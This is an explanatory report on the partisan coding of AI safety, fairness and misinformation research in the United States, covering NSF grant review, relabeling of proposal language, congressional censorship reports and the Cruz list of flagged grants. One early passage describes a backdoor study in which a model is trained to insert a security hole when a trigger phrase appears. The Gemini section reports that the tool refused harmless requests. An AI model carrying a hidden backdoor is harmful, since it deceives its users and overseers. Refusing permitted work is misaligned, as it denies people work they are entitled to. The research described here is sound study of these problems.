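# Partisan coding of AI safety research in the United States and the relabeling of grant language

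## What do the words mean, and how is a US research grant awarded?

Between 2023 and 2026, research on AI safety, algorithmic fairness and online misinformation acquired a partisan reputation in the United States, as some politicians and federal officials came to associate these subjects and their vocabulary with one party. *Political coding* is the process by which people come to see a research subject as belonging to one party, whatever its content. The words in a grant proposal then began to affect its standing with federal funders, and some researchers responded by *relabeling* their work, describing it in different terms to suit the funder.

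The National Science Foundation (NSF), an independent federal agency that Congress created in 1950, is the funder at the center of the dispute. It supplies about a quarter of federal support for basic research at colleges and universities, according to its *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)* (2024). It also publishes short descriptions of the projects it funds, so outsiders can study its wording more easily than that of most funders.

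### The three research fields

*Fairness research* measures or reduces differences in how an algorithm treats groups of people. For example, a team might study speech recognition software for transcribing emergency calls. The team would record speakers of several dialects making mock calls, count the words the software gets wrong for each dialect, and then try to train a version with a smaller gap in error rates between dialects.

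*AI safety research* aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, malfunction or a system's pursuit of goals its makers did not intend. In one kind of project, a team trains a language model to write sound computer code but to insert a security hole when the request contains a certain phrase. A second team, which doesn't know the phrase, then inspects the model. If the second team finds nothing, developers have reason to doubt that they would notice a similar fault that arose by accident.

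*Misinformation research* is the study of how false or misleading claims spread, who believes them, and what reduces the spread or the belief. In a typical experiment, a few thousand volunteers see a feed of true and false headlines. Half of them see a warning label on the false headlines, and the researchers compare how often each half chooses to share those headlines.

The fields overlap. Researchers in all three could study a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice, and does so more often in Spanish than in English, but they would ask different questions about it. Fairness researchers compare how well software works for different groups, so software that fails every caller equally often would pass the dialect test, even though it could still get people killed. AI safety researchers care more about how severe the harm is than how it is distributed. Misinformation research often doesn't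 involve AI (the headline experiment needs none), and it requires someone to decide which claims are false, whereas the call-center study requires no closely comparable judgment.

### Robustness, reliability and security

Researchers who relabel their work often use one of three engineering words. *Reliability* is the likelihood that a system does its job for a stated period under stated conditions. A reliable transcriber runs all year without crashing. *Robustness* is how well a system keeps performing when its inputs or conditions change, such as when there is a siren in the background, a bad phone line, or an accent that was missing from the training recordings. *Security* is protection against people who mean harm, such as an intruder who alters transcripts or a prankster who plays a sound designed to make the software record the wrong address.

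An unfamiliar accent is a change of input, so part of the fairness project legitimately counts as robustness work. But an engineer could run a sound robustness test with sirens and bad phone lines without comparing two groups of callers.

### From submission to award

Suppose a computer scientist at a state university writes a proposal for the call-center study. The university submits it, since NSF takes proposals from organizations on behalf of individuals. For fiscal year 2024, NSF expected to evaluate more than 46,500 proposals and make about 12,900 awards, a little over one for every four proposals.

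The proposal goes to a program officer, a scientist, engineer or educator at NSF who handles proposals in the field. According to NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions*, program officers first check that the proposal is complete and follows the rules, and NSF may return it without review if it fails this check. The program officer then looks for outside experts to review it. There are usually three to ten, according to the 2023 edition of *Chapter III*, the part of NSF's guide that covers review.

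NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a staff memo dated December 1, cut the minimum number of reviews per proposal from three to two. A 43-day government shutdown had left a backlog of unreviewed proposals, and the agency had lost many of its staff. The memo lets an NSF employee write one of the two reviews in the rare cases when not enough outside reviews come in. It also lets a program officer recommend an award without a panel discussion if the individual reviews support it. A week later, NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) added the lower minimum to the agency's public rules.

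Reviewers judge every proposal on two criteria: *intellectual merit*, the potential to advance knowledge, and *broader impacts*, the potential to benefit society and contribute to specific, desired outcomes. Under the rules, a proposal must meet both. For the call-center study, the intellectual merit might be a new training method, and the broader impact might be that dispatchers understand callers sooner.

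The reviewers only advise. The program officer weighs their opinions along with other factors and recommends an award or a rejection to the division director, who normally gives the final scientific approval. This can take six months. Only a grants and agreements officer can then commit the government's money. NSF warns applicants that a program officer's encouragement is not a commitment, and there is none until the grants and agreements officer signs.

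Who should have authority over the program officer is disputed. The December 2025 memo, in its passage on conference and workshop grants, already refers to a final sign-off by NSF's chief science officer to satisfy an executive order on grant oversight. In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) went further and proposed government-wide rules. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) explains that these rules would give political appointees approval power over grants and let agencies end active ones when priorities change. NSF drafted a new guide to match. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) summarizes the first draft, under which senior leadership would have reviewed funding recommendations.

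After receiving more than 3,200 comments, NSF removed the provisions tied to the unfinished White House rule, at least for now. *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026) reports this change and adds that Congress has barred the budget office from further action on that rule until December 11, 2026. *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026) reads the revised draft as reaffirming the established review process and sending recommendations to a "supervisory senior scientist".

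### The seven broader-impact goals

Broader impacts is a legal requirement. Congress wrote it into law with the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 and revised the goals in January 2017. The current list, in section 1862p-14 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, has seven entries:

1. increasing the economic competitiveness of the United States
2. advancing the health and welfare of the American public
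3. supporting the national defense
4. enhancing partnerships between universities and industry
5. developing a globally competitive workforce in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), through better teaching from pre-kindergarten to the undergraduate years
6. improving public scientific literacy and engagement with science
7. expanding the participation of women and people from underrepresented groups in STEM

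Applicants choose among these goals. A staff report by the House Science Committee Democrats notes that NSF does not prescribe what a proposal's broader impact should be. Many researchers cite public engagement, teaching or outreach to groups with few members in science. The call-center team could cite only the second goal, or it could also promise summer internships for students from underrepresented groups and cite the seventh.

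In guidance on its priorities, NSF (2025) told applicants to prioritize the first six goals over the seventh, wider participation. The seventh goal is still in the law and applicants may still pursue it, but they must keep all outreach and recruitment open to every American. They may direct activities at groups defined by characteristics such as race or sex only as part of a broader effort. The guidance attributes the goals to the 2010 act, but its numbering fits only the 2017 revision. The original list had eight goals, with wider participation third and national security last.

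Many NSF staff find the broader impacts criterion hard to apply. The National Science Board (2025), which sets policy for the agency, reported a staff survey in which 96 percent of respondents found it clear how to assess intellectual merit, but only 53 percent said the same of broader impacts. In the survey, 61 percent gave more weight to intellectual merit, 34 percent weighed the two equally and 5 percent gave more weight to broader impacts. The board wants to rename the broader impacts criterion "Societal Benefits". An applicant's choice of words probably matters more when the standard is this vague, and applicants are also most likely to write about women, minorities or underrepresented groups when they address broader impacts.

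### The award abstract

If the call-center study wins its grant, NSF publishes an *award abstract*, a short public description with a title. The program officer may ask the researcher to help write it, but it is NSF's document. When people count words in abstracts to learn how scientists have changed their language, some of the changes they find may therefore come from agency staff.

Under a nearby section of the U.S. Code, Congress also requires NSF to justify the spending in each public notice of a funded project, explain how the project serves the agency's mission and addresses both review criteria, and state the research goals so that non-specialists can understand them. In a notice to researchers, NSF called abstracts "the public face" of its investments.

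Anyone can search funded projects by keyword on NSF's website, but the full proposal has to be requested under the Freedom of Information Act, and NSF removes private or proprietary material before releasing it. An older article, Social Science Space's *NSF Changes Guidelines for Informative Titles, Abstracts*, described the title and abstract as the only project documents routinely public before the findings appear. Journalists, rivals and Senate aides who want to know what NSF funds therefore usually read the abstract.

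An abstract is a poor stand-in for the plan of work because it contains little about how many people a team will recruit, what the team will measure or which comparisons it will run. The abstract also has to cover broader impacts, so one for a project on computer chip design may mention a coding camp for girls. A simple keyword search would return that project alongside one that studies sex discrimination. The House Democrats make a similar complaint about the Cruz database, the list of 3,483 NSF grants that Senator Ted Cruz's committee staff published in February 2025.

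### Four degrees of relabeling

A *flagged word* is a word or phrase that causes a committee or agency to single out a grant for review. Suppose "bias" and "underrepresented" are flagged words, and the call-center proposal contains both. Its title is "Reducing Bias in Speech Recognition for Emergency Calls", and its stated purpose is fair treatment of callers from underrepresented groups. The researchers plan to record 600 volunteers who speak four dialects, compare the software's error rates across the dialects, and develop a training method that narrows the gap.

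The lightest change is *word substitution*, which replaces a flagged word and leaves the plan of work unchanged. For example, "bias" becomes "error gaps", and "underrepresented groups" becomes "callers whose speech is rare in the training data". The purpose is still fair treatment, and a specialist would recognize the project at once.

*Reframing* gives the same work a different stated purpose. The applicant now titles the proposal "Dependable Speech Recognition for Emergency Response" and justifies it on grounds of public safety and disaster readiness. The team still records 600 people and compares four dialects. This need not be dishonest. Sending an ambulance to the wrong street is a safety problem whatever dialect the caller speaks, and the applicant could have cited public welfare and national defense as goals from the start.

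*Narrowing* goes further, because the researcher drops an aim, a measurement or a study population to fit the project's new description. The team might test the software against sirens and bad phone lines and report a single error rate for all callers. That would be a good robustness study, but the overall error rate can fall while the gap between dialects stays the same, and nobody on the project would find out. Narrowing can also be partial. For example, the team might keep all four dialects in the recordings but not report their results separately.

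The last degree is *abandonment*. The researcher gives up the question, or doesn't apply for the money.

A reader who has only the abstract may be unable to tell the reframed project from the narrowed one, because both could have the same title and the same paragraph about emergency response. The difference is that the reframed project still counts errors by dialect, a detail that may appear only in the full proposal. An abandoned project is even harder to trace, since NSF publishes abstracts only for the work it funds.

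## How did misinformation, fairness and AI safety research become partisan subjects?

Misinformation research was the first of the three fields to gain a partisan reputation, because of a fight over social media. Fairness and AI safety research followed in 2024, when House Republicans began describing federal AI policy as a new stage of the same campaign to control speech.

### The fight over content moderation

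Social media companies had acted against false claims for years before the partisan fight over misinformation began. In the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett recounts that Facebook began in 2016 to fact-check and demote misleading claims about elections, and in 2018 to remove false health claims. In 2020 the major platforms extended these policies to the pandemic, removing or demoting posts that questioned masks or vaccines. A month before that year's presidential election, several platforms also suppressed a news report about a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, the Democratic candidate's son, because they believed the story came from a Russian hacking operation. The laptop was real, and federal prosecutors used it as evidence against him in 2024. After the 2020 election, the platforms acted against users who questioned the result.

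Many conservatives saw a pattern, since the suppressed posts so often helped Republicans or criticized pandemic rules that Democrats supported. They also suspected that the government was behind the suppression, and officials had been in touch with the companies. In 2021 White House staff pressed Facebook in particular to suppress vaccine misinformation. One of them, unhappy with the company's answers, wrote, "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it." In public, the White House raised possible changes to antitrust law and to Section 230, which shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

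Other agencies were less forceful. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent platforms examples of false claims about the pandemic. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) forwarded other people's reports of false claims about elections, usually with a note that it would neither reward nor punish a company for its response.

University researchers became part of the dispute because some reported posts to platforms as well as studying them. In 2020 the Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition led by teams at Stanford and the University of Washington, tracked rumors about voting and alerted platforms to some of them. Jim Hoft, who runs the conservative website The Gateway Pundit, later complained in court that his work appeared on a CISA spreadsheet of flagged posts. According to the spreadsheet, the partnership, a private group, had reported one of the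 site's articles to Twitter. It did not show whether Twitter acted on the report.

In January 2023, the new Republican majority in the House set up a Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government within the Judiciary Committee. Its chairman, Jim Jordan of Ohio, demanded records from the universities. That November his staff alleged in a report that federal agencies had worked through the partnership to censor Americans' political speech.

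### Track F and WiseDex

In a February 6, 2024 interim report called *The Weaponization of the National Science Foundation*, the subcommittee's staff accused NSF, the researchers' funder, of paying for AI tools that would censor speech "at scale". The money came from the Convergence Accelerator, an NSF program that pays teams to turn research into usable products. One branch of the program, Track F, opened in 2021 under the title "Trust & Authenticity in Communication Systems".

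The Washington Times (2024) put the total at nearly $40 million, of which $13 million went to three universities and a software company. The whole sum, spread over several years, is less than half a percent of what NSF spends in one. The Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024) gives the three universities' shares:

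- The University of Wisconsin–Madison received $5.75 million for CourseCorrect, a tool that at first offered guidance on misinformation about subjects such as vaccines and the origin of COVID-19. By 2024 the team was using it to promote fact-checking about food safety.
- The University of Michigan received $750,000 for WiseDex.
- The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received $750,000 for Search Lit, a set of tools to help students recognize misinformation.

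The committee's most damaging quotation came from WiseDex, a Michigan team's project to combine the judgments of ordinary people with AI so that a platform could flag more of the posts it considers harmful misinformation. In a pitch to NSF, a researcher explained that the service would help "policy makers at platforms" who wanted to hand hard decisions to someone outside the company, "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". The pitch also described a hypothetical customer who wanted to "get people off our backs for how we act on misinfo".

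*Biden's AI plan to censor you revealed* (2024), a newspaper article that the House Judiciary Committee reposted, interprets the pitch to mean that government officials might make the moderation decisions. The quoted words don't support that. The "policy makers" are company employees who write content rules, and "someone outside the company" could be the panel of ordinary people on whom the design relied. But even on a fair reading the pitch is bad, because an applicant for public money called the product's job censorship and promised to spare companies the blame for it.

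The committee also quoted researchers on the people they hoped to help. The MIT team listed military veterans, older adults, military families, and rural and indigenous communities as especially vulnerable to false claims. In emails, researchers worried that Republicans were more easily fooled than other people. A University of Washington researcher funded by a different NSF program wrote to an NSF official that countering disinformation is "inherently political" and ultimately "censorship".

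These quotations are good evidence of the researchers' attitudes and of political risks that NSF could have foreseen, but weak evidence that anyone was prevented from speaking. Search Lit was a teaching aid and removed no posts. WiseDex was meant for moderation, but the team did not win the program's second round of funding. The article that the committee reposted concedes that it was unclear whether researchers had finished any of the tools or whether any company would adopt them.

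On the day of the report, Jordan subpoenaed NSF for its internal records. He wrote to the director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, that Congress needed to know how far NSF officials had "coerced, pressured, worked with, or relied upon" technology companies and others to censor speech. An NSF spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that NSF does not engage in censorship and has no role in content policies. The spokesperson said NSF had funded research on technologies such as deepfakes because the law and congressional guidance called for it.

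Senator Ted Cruz sent similar written questions to an NSF official. The questions, in Vote Smart's *Sen. Cruz Demands Answers on Taxpayer-Funded Censorship*, include a heading on "censorship projects". He also asked how a $5 million award to George Washington University, for a toolkit to support journalists facing harassment campaigns, served NSF's mission to promote the progress of science.

Three senior Democrats on the House science committee, Zoe Lofgren, Valerie Foushee and Haley Stevens, replied to Jordan the next day. Their statement, *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2024), called the report a "baseless partisan attack" and compared it with earlier Republican attacks on climate scientists. They said researchers, including undergraduates, had received death threats from online mobs, and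 that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using disinformation to weaken American democracy. They also pointed out that oversight of NSF belongs to the science committee.

The reply gives reasons to fund the field but doesn't address the WiseDex pitch or the emails. It also added to the subject's political coding, because the three Democrats described the research as a threat to "the right-wing disinformation machine". By February 2024, senior members of both parties were describing misinformation research as harmful to the right.

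### What the Supreme Court did and did not decide

Courts were already considering whether officials had unlawfully pressured the platforms. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had sued dozens of federal officials and agencies in 2022. A district judge sided with them in July 2023 and broadly restricted officials' contacts with the platforms. The Fifth Circuit narrowed the order but agreed with much of the judge's reasoning. It concluded that the White House, the Surgeon General's office and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had likely coerced the platforms, and that the CDC and CISA had significantly encouraged them without coercion.

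On June 26, 2024, the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Barrett's majority opinion rests on *standing*, the requirement that people who sue show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Since the plaintiffs wanted an order about the government's future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them because of a government defendant's actions.

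Past restrictions mattered only as evidence of what might happen next, and most of the plaintiffs could not connect theirs to the government. Three plaintiffs were doctors who had criticized lockdowns and mandates. One of them, Jay Bhattacharya, became director of the National Institutes of Health in 2025. All three were first restricted in 2020, before the White House and the CDC began talking to the platforms involved. Jill Hines, a health activist, had the best case, but Facebook had acted against her before almost all of its communications with the officials. Those communications had also become much less frequent by the time she sued.

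The majority did not decide whether the government had violated the First Amendment, and it expressed no view on the Fifth Circuit's test for coercion. Both sides can cite its remarks about the evidence. Barrett wrote that the officials "played a role in at least some" moderation choices. She also wrote that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and often used their own judgment, and that many of the district judge's findings appeared clearly wrong. For example, he had cited "censorship requests" that turned out to concern an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter.

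Justice Samuel Alito dissented with Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch. According to National Review, they thought at least one plaintiff had standing and addressed the First Amendment question. The Louisiana Attorney General's Office quotes them calling the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional".

So Democrats who say the Court cleared the Biden administration are wrong, as are Republicans who say the case proved a federal censorship program. Jordan's House Judiciary Committee had some evidence of influence that doesn't depend on any one plaintiff. Its *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024), published that May, said that Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their policies by the end of 2021 in response to White House criticism. Barrett's chronology complicates this, at least for Facebook, which announced an expansion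 of its pandemic rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began communicating with it.

The lawsuit ended in a settlement with the Trump administration. The consent decree of March 2026 bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening five named platforms with punishment to get protected speech removed, according to *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* from the Free Speech Center at MTSU. The agencies may still give platforms information and say publicly that a post is wrong, as long as they don't attach a threat.

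### How safety and equity came under one heading

None of this had much to do with fairness or AI safety research. Those fields became connected to the dispute partly because of how the Biden administration wrote its AI policy.

In October 2022 the White House published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a nonbinding statement of five principles. The first two were safe and effective AI systems and protection from *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unjustified differences in how automated systems treat people of different races, sexes, religions and so on. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which listed safety, security and the management of "harmful bias" among the features of trustworthy AI. That summer seven AI companies made voluntary promises to the White House that covered both safety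 testing before release and research on bias and discrimination.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI continued the pattern. One part dealt with models that might help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Another dealt with equity and civil rights, and extended a broader policy to AI that also shaped the administration's approach to diversity at the science agencies.

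Combining these subjects made practical sense. In the weeks before release, a developer can test a model for racial bias and for whether it helps with cyberattacks, and some faults are both unfair and unsafe. But the combination gave anyone who disliked the equity provisions a reason to distrust the safety ones. Social media companies also already called their moderation departments "trust and safety" teams, so a conservative who had watched such a team remove posts might well take "AI safety" to mean more moderation.

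Some free speech advocates were already making that connection. On the day of the Track F report, Greg Lukianoff, who runs the nonpartisan free speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), testified before Jordan's subcommittee. He warned that a panic over AI could let a few people decide, in the name of safety or alignment, which ideas and questions everyone else may explore (Lukianoff, 2024, *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*). In a report on CISA, the Senate Commerce Committee likewise told Congress that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" were moving from social media to AI.

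### The Gemini images

Two weeks later, Google provided an easily understood example. Its chatbot, Gemini, had recently gained the ability to generate pictures of people, and users were posting the results. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over the tool's apparent refusal to draw white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that Elon Musk was among the critics who called Google "woke". Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on February 22.

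The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive responsible, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, since someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to belong to one ethnic group. The tuning did not allow for requests where a range is plainly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

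Partisans did not invent the faults. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described much the same errors as the technology press, though in a sharper tone, and Google admitted them. The episode showed that an attempt to reduce bias can make a system less accurate. Fairness researchers would reply that Google did the job badly, that a tool that draws every doctor as a white man is also faulty, and that competent work would correct this without making images of German soldiers in 1943 inaccurate.

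Raghavan said the tuning was meant to serve Google's worldwide customers and didn't mention the government. A company's account of its own embarrassment isn't conclusive, but anyone who blames federal policy for the pictures needs other evidence.

### "Censorship's Next Frontier"

On December 18, 2024, Jordan's committee published a second interim report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, about the federal government and AI. The report included a timeline of what staff considered government coercion of AI companies. Among the entries were the US AI Safety Institute, a NIST office that the Trump administration renamed in 2025, and the institute's tests of new models.

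Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican who served on the subcommittee, quotes the report's main claims at length. According to Hageman (2026), in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, staff wrote that the Biden administration regulated new models "directly and indirectly" and that companies "raced to comply with the government's directives". Stated step by step, the argument runs roughly as follows:

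1. People increasingly read, write and look things up with AI models, so control over what the models produce is control over speech.
2. The Biden administration had already pressured social media companies to suppress lawful speech.
3. It then pressured AI companies to "advance equity", stop "algorithmic discrimination" and reduce "harmful and biased outputs".
4. The companies complied, and even let the government inspect models before the public could use them.
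5. The government was therefore acquiring the power to censor speech through AI.

The claim that controlling AI models means controlling speech is plausible, and it becomes more so as more people use them. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's output, but an official who could control a popular chatbot's answers about elections would have great influence over public debate.

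The claim about social media is partly established. Officials pressed the platforms and affected some of their decisions, but the Supreme Court did not decide whether they broke the law. Even proof that White House staff broke the law in 2021 would be weak evidence about NIST's conduct, because NIST had different staff and a different job.

The claim about pressure on AI companies depends on which policy one has in mind, because the policies dealt with very different things.

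| Federal activity | What it mainly concerned | Were companies obliged to take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Track F grants | Tools to study or counter false claims online | No |
| Policy on algorithmic discrimination | Decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and some generated text and images | Partly: existing civil rights law applied, but most of the new AI guidance was voluntary |
| Reports to the Commerce Department under the 2023 order | Very large models that might help with weapons or cyberattacks, or escape human control | Yes, but the order gave the department no power to block a release |
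| AI Safety Institute tests | Dangerous capabilities | No: companies signed voluntary agreements |

The best evidence about speech is in the policies on bias. A request to reduce "harmful and biased outputs" concerns what a model writes or draws. Biden's order also told the White House budget office to recommend safeguards against "misleading" and "inflammatory" outputs, words that could describe much ordinary political argument. That passage asked only for recommendations about AI that federal agencies use, but a company that sells one model to everyone might still change it for all its customers to suit the government.

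Most work on algorithmic discrimination, however, has little to do with anyone's opinions. Closing the gap between dialects in the call-center study would not suppress anyone, and neither would a bank checking whether its lending software rejects qualified applicants because of their race. People do disagree about whether the law should forbid unintended unequal results, but that dispute is about civil rights law and would exist without chatbots.

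The tests by the AI Safety Institute are the report's weakest evidence of censorship. In the same month, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) described a joint US and UK test of o1 before its release. The institutes tested how well the model could carry out cybersecurity tasks, help with biology, and develop software and AI. Testing whether a model can break into a computer does not involve asking it about political topics such as vaccine mandates. Calling it censorship to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a pathogen more dangerous would use the word much more broadly than in the bitter dispute over social media.

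### Was voluntary testing coercive?

OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. In its published account of o1, OpenAI describes the tests as "part of our continued effort to partner with external experts". The statement alone doesn't show whether OpenAI was a willing partner, because a company nervous about offending the agency would write the same thing.

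In May 2024, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, a case about a New York insurance regulator. The justices asked whether an official's conduct, viewed in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. A threat can therefore be implicit, and calling a program voluntary doesn't protect it. For the AI Safety Institute, good evidence of coercion might be an email that linked model access to a federal contract, a company that refused a test and then faced an investigation, or a model that changed its answers on a political subject at the institute's request.

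Neither the timeline nor the published tests supply evidence of this kind. A timeline can show that companies cooperated after officials asked them to, but AI companies had their own reasons to want the tests, including free access to government specialists in weapons and cybersecurity. In *Murthy*, Barrett rejected a similar inference about social media because the platforms had independent reasons to moderate. The reporting rule in the 2023 order was compulsory, so the staff were right that some regulation was direct, but the rule concerned dangerous capabilities. As of December 2024, nobody had shown that the testing was coercive, though private pressure, which outsiders could not have seen, remains possible.

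A careful Republican can concede the point about testing and still have a strong argument, because the argument doesn't require proof that censorship has already happened. The term "harmful bias" has no fixed meaning. Someone must decide which differences are harmful, and people disagree about this along party lines. One official may want a model to correct a stereotype, while another sees the correction as a refusal to state an accurate but unwelcome statistic. If the government promotes such a term, sees new models before the public does and is also a large customer, companies may adopt its view of contested questions without being threatened. Officials of either party could use that influence. Gemini showed how far a company might go without a government order, and the WiseDex pitch showed that at least some grant applicants knew they were offering to help with what they themselves called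 censorship.

Democrats can reply with good reason that the committee gave one name to activities that have little in common. Its account of a single censorship campaign included a White House official who demands the removal of a post, a professor who teaches students to check sources, a bank that audits its lending software and a government scientist who tests whether a model can help make a weapon. Evidence against the official then counted against the others. Even if nobody intends this result, a member of Congress who accepts the committee's description has a reason to cut research on biological weapons because of a dispute about Facebook.

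Both arguments can be right because they are about different things. The Republican argument is about vague terms in the policies on bias. It is a good reason to define those terms narrowly or to keep the government out of decisions about lawful opinions, but not to stop measuring error rates or testing for dangerous capabilities. The Democratic argument is about the committee's categories, and doesn't clarify what "harmful bias" means.

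AI safety was still far from a fully partisan subject at the end of 2024, at least in Congress. On December 17, the day before *Censorship's Next Frontier* appeared, a House task force led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, published a report on AI. Members of both parties produced the 253-page report, which contains 66 key findings and 89 recommendations, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024).

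## How did a Senate committee flag 3,483 science grants, and how accurate was the list?

In October 2024, a month before the presidential election, Republican staff on the Senate Commerce Committee published a report on NSF called *Division. Extremism. Ideology*. They searched the public descriptions of 32,198 grants for words they connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and concluded that 3,483 of the grants, worth $2.05 billion, promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist" ideas, by which they meant theories that divide people into oppressors and oppressed.

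The staff did not publish the list itself until February 2025, when Ted Cruz had become chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee. According to the committee's accompanying press release, *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF*, he had asked for "significant scrutiny" of the listed awards. NSF later told a court that it had taken the search terms for its own grant review directly from the report, according to Higher Ed Dive.

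### The committee's case

The report's argument starts with a memo that President Biden issued on January 27, 2021, a week after taking office. The memo set up a task force on scientific integrity and asked it to review, among other things, how DEI practices affect the integrity of science. In 2022 the task force told agencies to build diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility "into all aspects of science planning, execution, and communication". It added that activities counter to these values "are disruptive to the conduct of science". The Senate Commerce Committee staff argued that the administration had inserted politics into science while claiming to keep politics out, and that NSF had gone along.

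The instruction was broad. "All aspects" of planning would include the choice of what to study, so a scientist who favors diversity in hiring could still object to the instruction.

Some of the grants also fit the staff's description. Columbia University received $4.4 million for a program to "decolonize geoscience". Iowa State University received almost $500,000, partly to test whether a curriculum changed engineering students' "social justice attitudes", and Virginia Tech received about $336,000 to train future DEI leaders in engineering education. The social aim is the main purpose of these projects. Taxpayers who reject their politics have a fair complaint, since NSF turns down most proposals and could have funded others instead.

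*In War Against DEI in Science, Researchers See Collateral Damage*, by Carr and Manto, includes an interview with Joseph Graves, a flagged biologist who helps lead a $26 million center on the microbes that live indoors. He wasn't surprised to be on the list, because NSF required research centers to include work on diversity and a culture of inclusion. Graves agrees with Cruz that the requirement existed, but he thinks it makes science better.

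Other parts of the report are much weaker. The staff blamed NSF for contributing to campus unrest over the war in Gaza, partly because 115 of 137 universities with protest encampments had received at least one NSF grant. They counted any grant, flagged or not, and most large American universities have at least one NSF grant.

They also wrote that NSF had funded researchers who filled their teams on the basis of ethnicity, cultural background or political views. Hicks (2025) pointed out in *Weaponized metascience* that universities hire most of the people who work on a grant and generally don't tell NSF whom they hired. The data the staff downloaded did not even name the lead researchers.

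### Did the share really rise from 0.29 to 27 percent?

In the report, the staff classified 0.29 percent of new grants in 2021 as DEI grants, and 27 percent in 2024. The Prepress gives more than 16 percent for 2022 and notes that the 2024 figure covers only January to April. NSF's programs make awards at different times of year, so the figure for all of 2024 could have been higher or lower.

The bigger problem is that the starting figure of 0.29 percent represents only about 30 of the roughly 10,000 grants a year in the staff's data. DeepAudit, a nonprofit that uses AI for research, found far more DEI language in 2021. According to *Gravy Train Ends* (Stepman, 2026), a column that welcomes the later crackdown on such grants, NSF awarded $3.4 billion that year in grants whose descriptions used at least one of seven terms, such as "equity", "gender" and "underrepresented". That is more than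 a third of NSF's annual budget of about $9 billion.

DeepAudit's test is looser, because a single word is enough, but this can't account for the difference. The Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001* reports that DeepAudit found DEI language in 34 percent of 2022 awards, about twice the committee's figure. For 2021 the gap is more than a hundredfold, though the comparison is rough because one figure counts dollars and the other counts grants. Researchers' vocabulary can't have changed that much in a year. More likely, a problem with the staff's data or code, such as shorter descriptions for that year, made them miss most of the 2021 grants. The staff did not publish their code, so outsiders can't tell.

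The dates also make it hard to attribute the whole rise to the task force. Its report came out in 2022, and the NSF integrity policy that the staff cited as a result of its work dates from 2024. DeepAudit found DEI language in more than half of NSF's education awards between 2018 and 2024, a period that includes most of Donald Trump's first term.

Even if the vocabulary did become more common, a word count can't show whether the kind of research the staff objected to did too. James Moore, an emeritus engineering professor who shares many of the staff's concerns, called the report's tone "very partisan" in Minding the Campus' *Division, Extremism, and Ideology at the National Science Foundation*. He acknowledged that researchers might have described otherwise good work in NSF's favorite jargon, but thought it more likely that NSF was rewarding "gibberish".

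The use of DEI language probably grew under Biden, given what the administration told the agencies. But the 2021 figure is too doubtful to serve as a baseline for the claimed ninetyfold increase.

### From 32,198 grants to 3,483

The staff downloaded data on every NSF grant awarded between January 20, 2021, and April 4, 2024, from USAspending.gov, the government's public record of its spending. To make a list of keywords, they found the most common words and phrases in the grant descriptions, picked those they associated with DEI, and added terms from two DEI glossaries. The list had 699 keywords in five categories: Status (145), Social Justice (172), Gender (156), Race (188) and Environmental Justice (38). They then narrowed the grants in six steps.

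| What the staff did | Grants removed | Grants left |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded all NSF grants from the period | – | 32,198 |
| Removed grants with no keyword | 3,099 | 29,099 |
| Removed grants with only one keyword | 3,118 | 25,981 |
| Used an Excel formula to check that the keywords formed DEI phrases | 13,686 | 12,295 |
| Removed grants with only one keyword again | 5,715 | 6,580 |
| Searched for words with several meanings | 3,066 | 3,514 |
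| Reviewed 1,461 grants individually | 31 | 3,483 |

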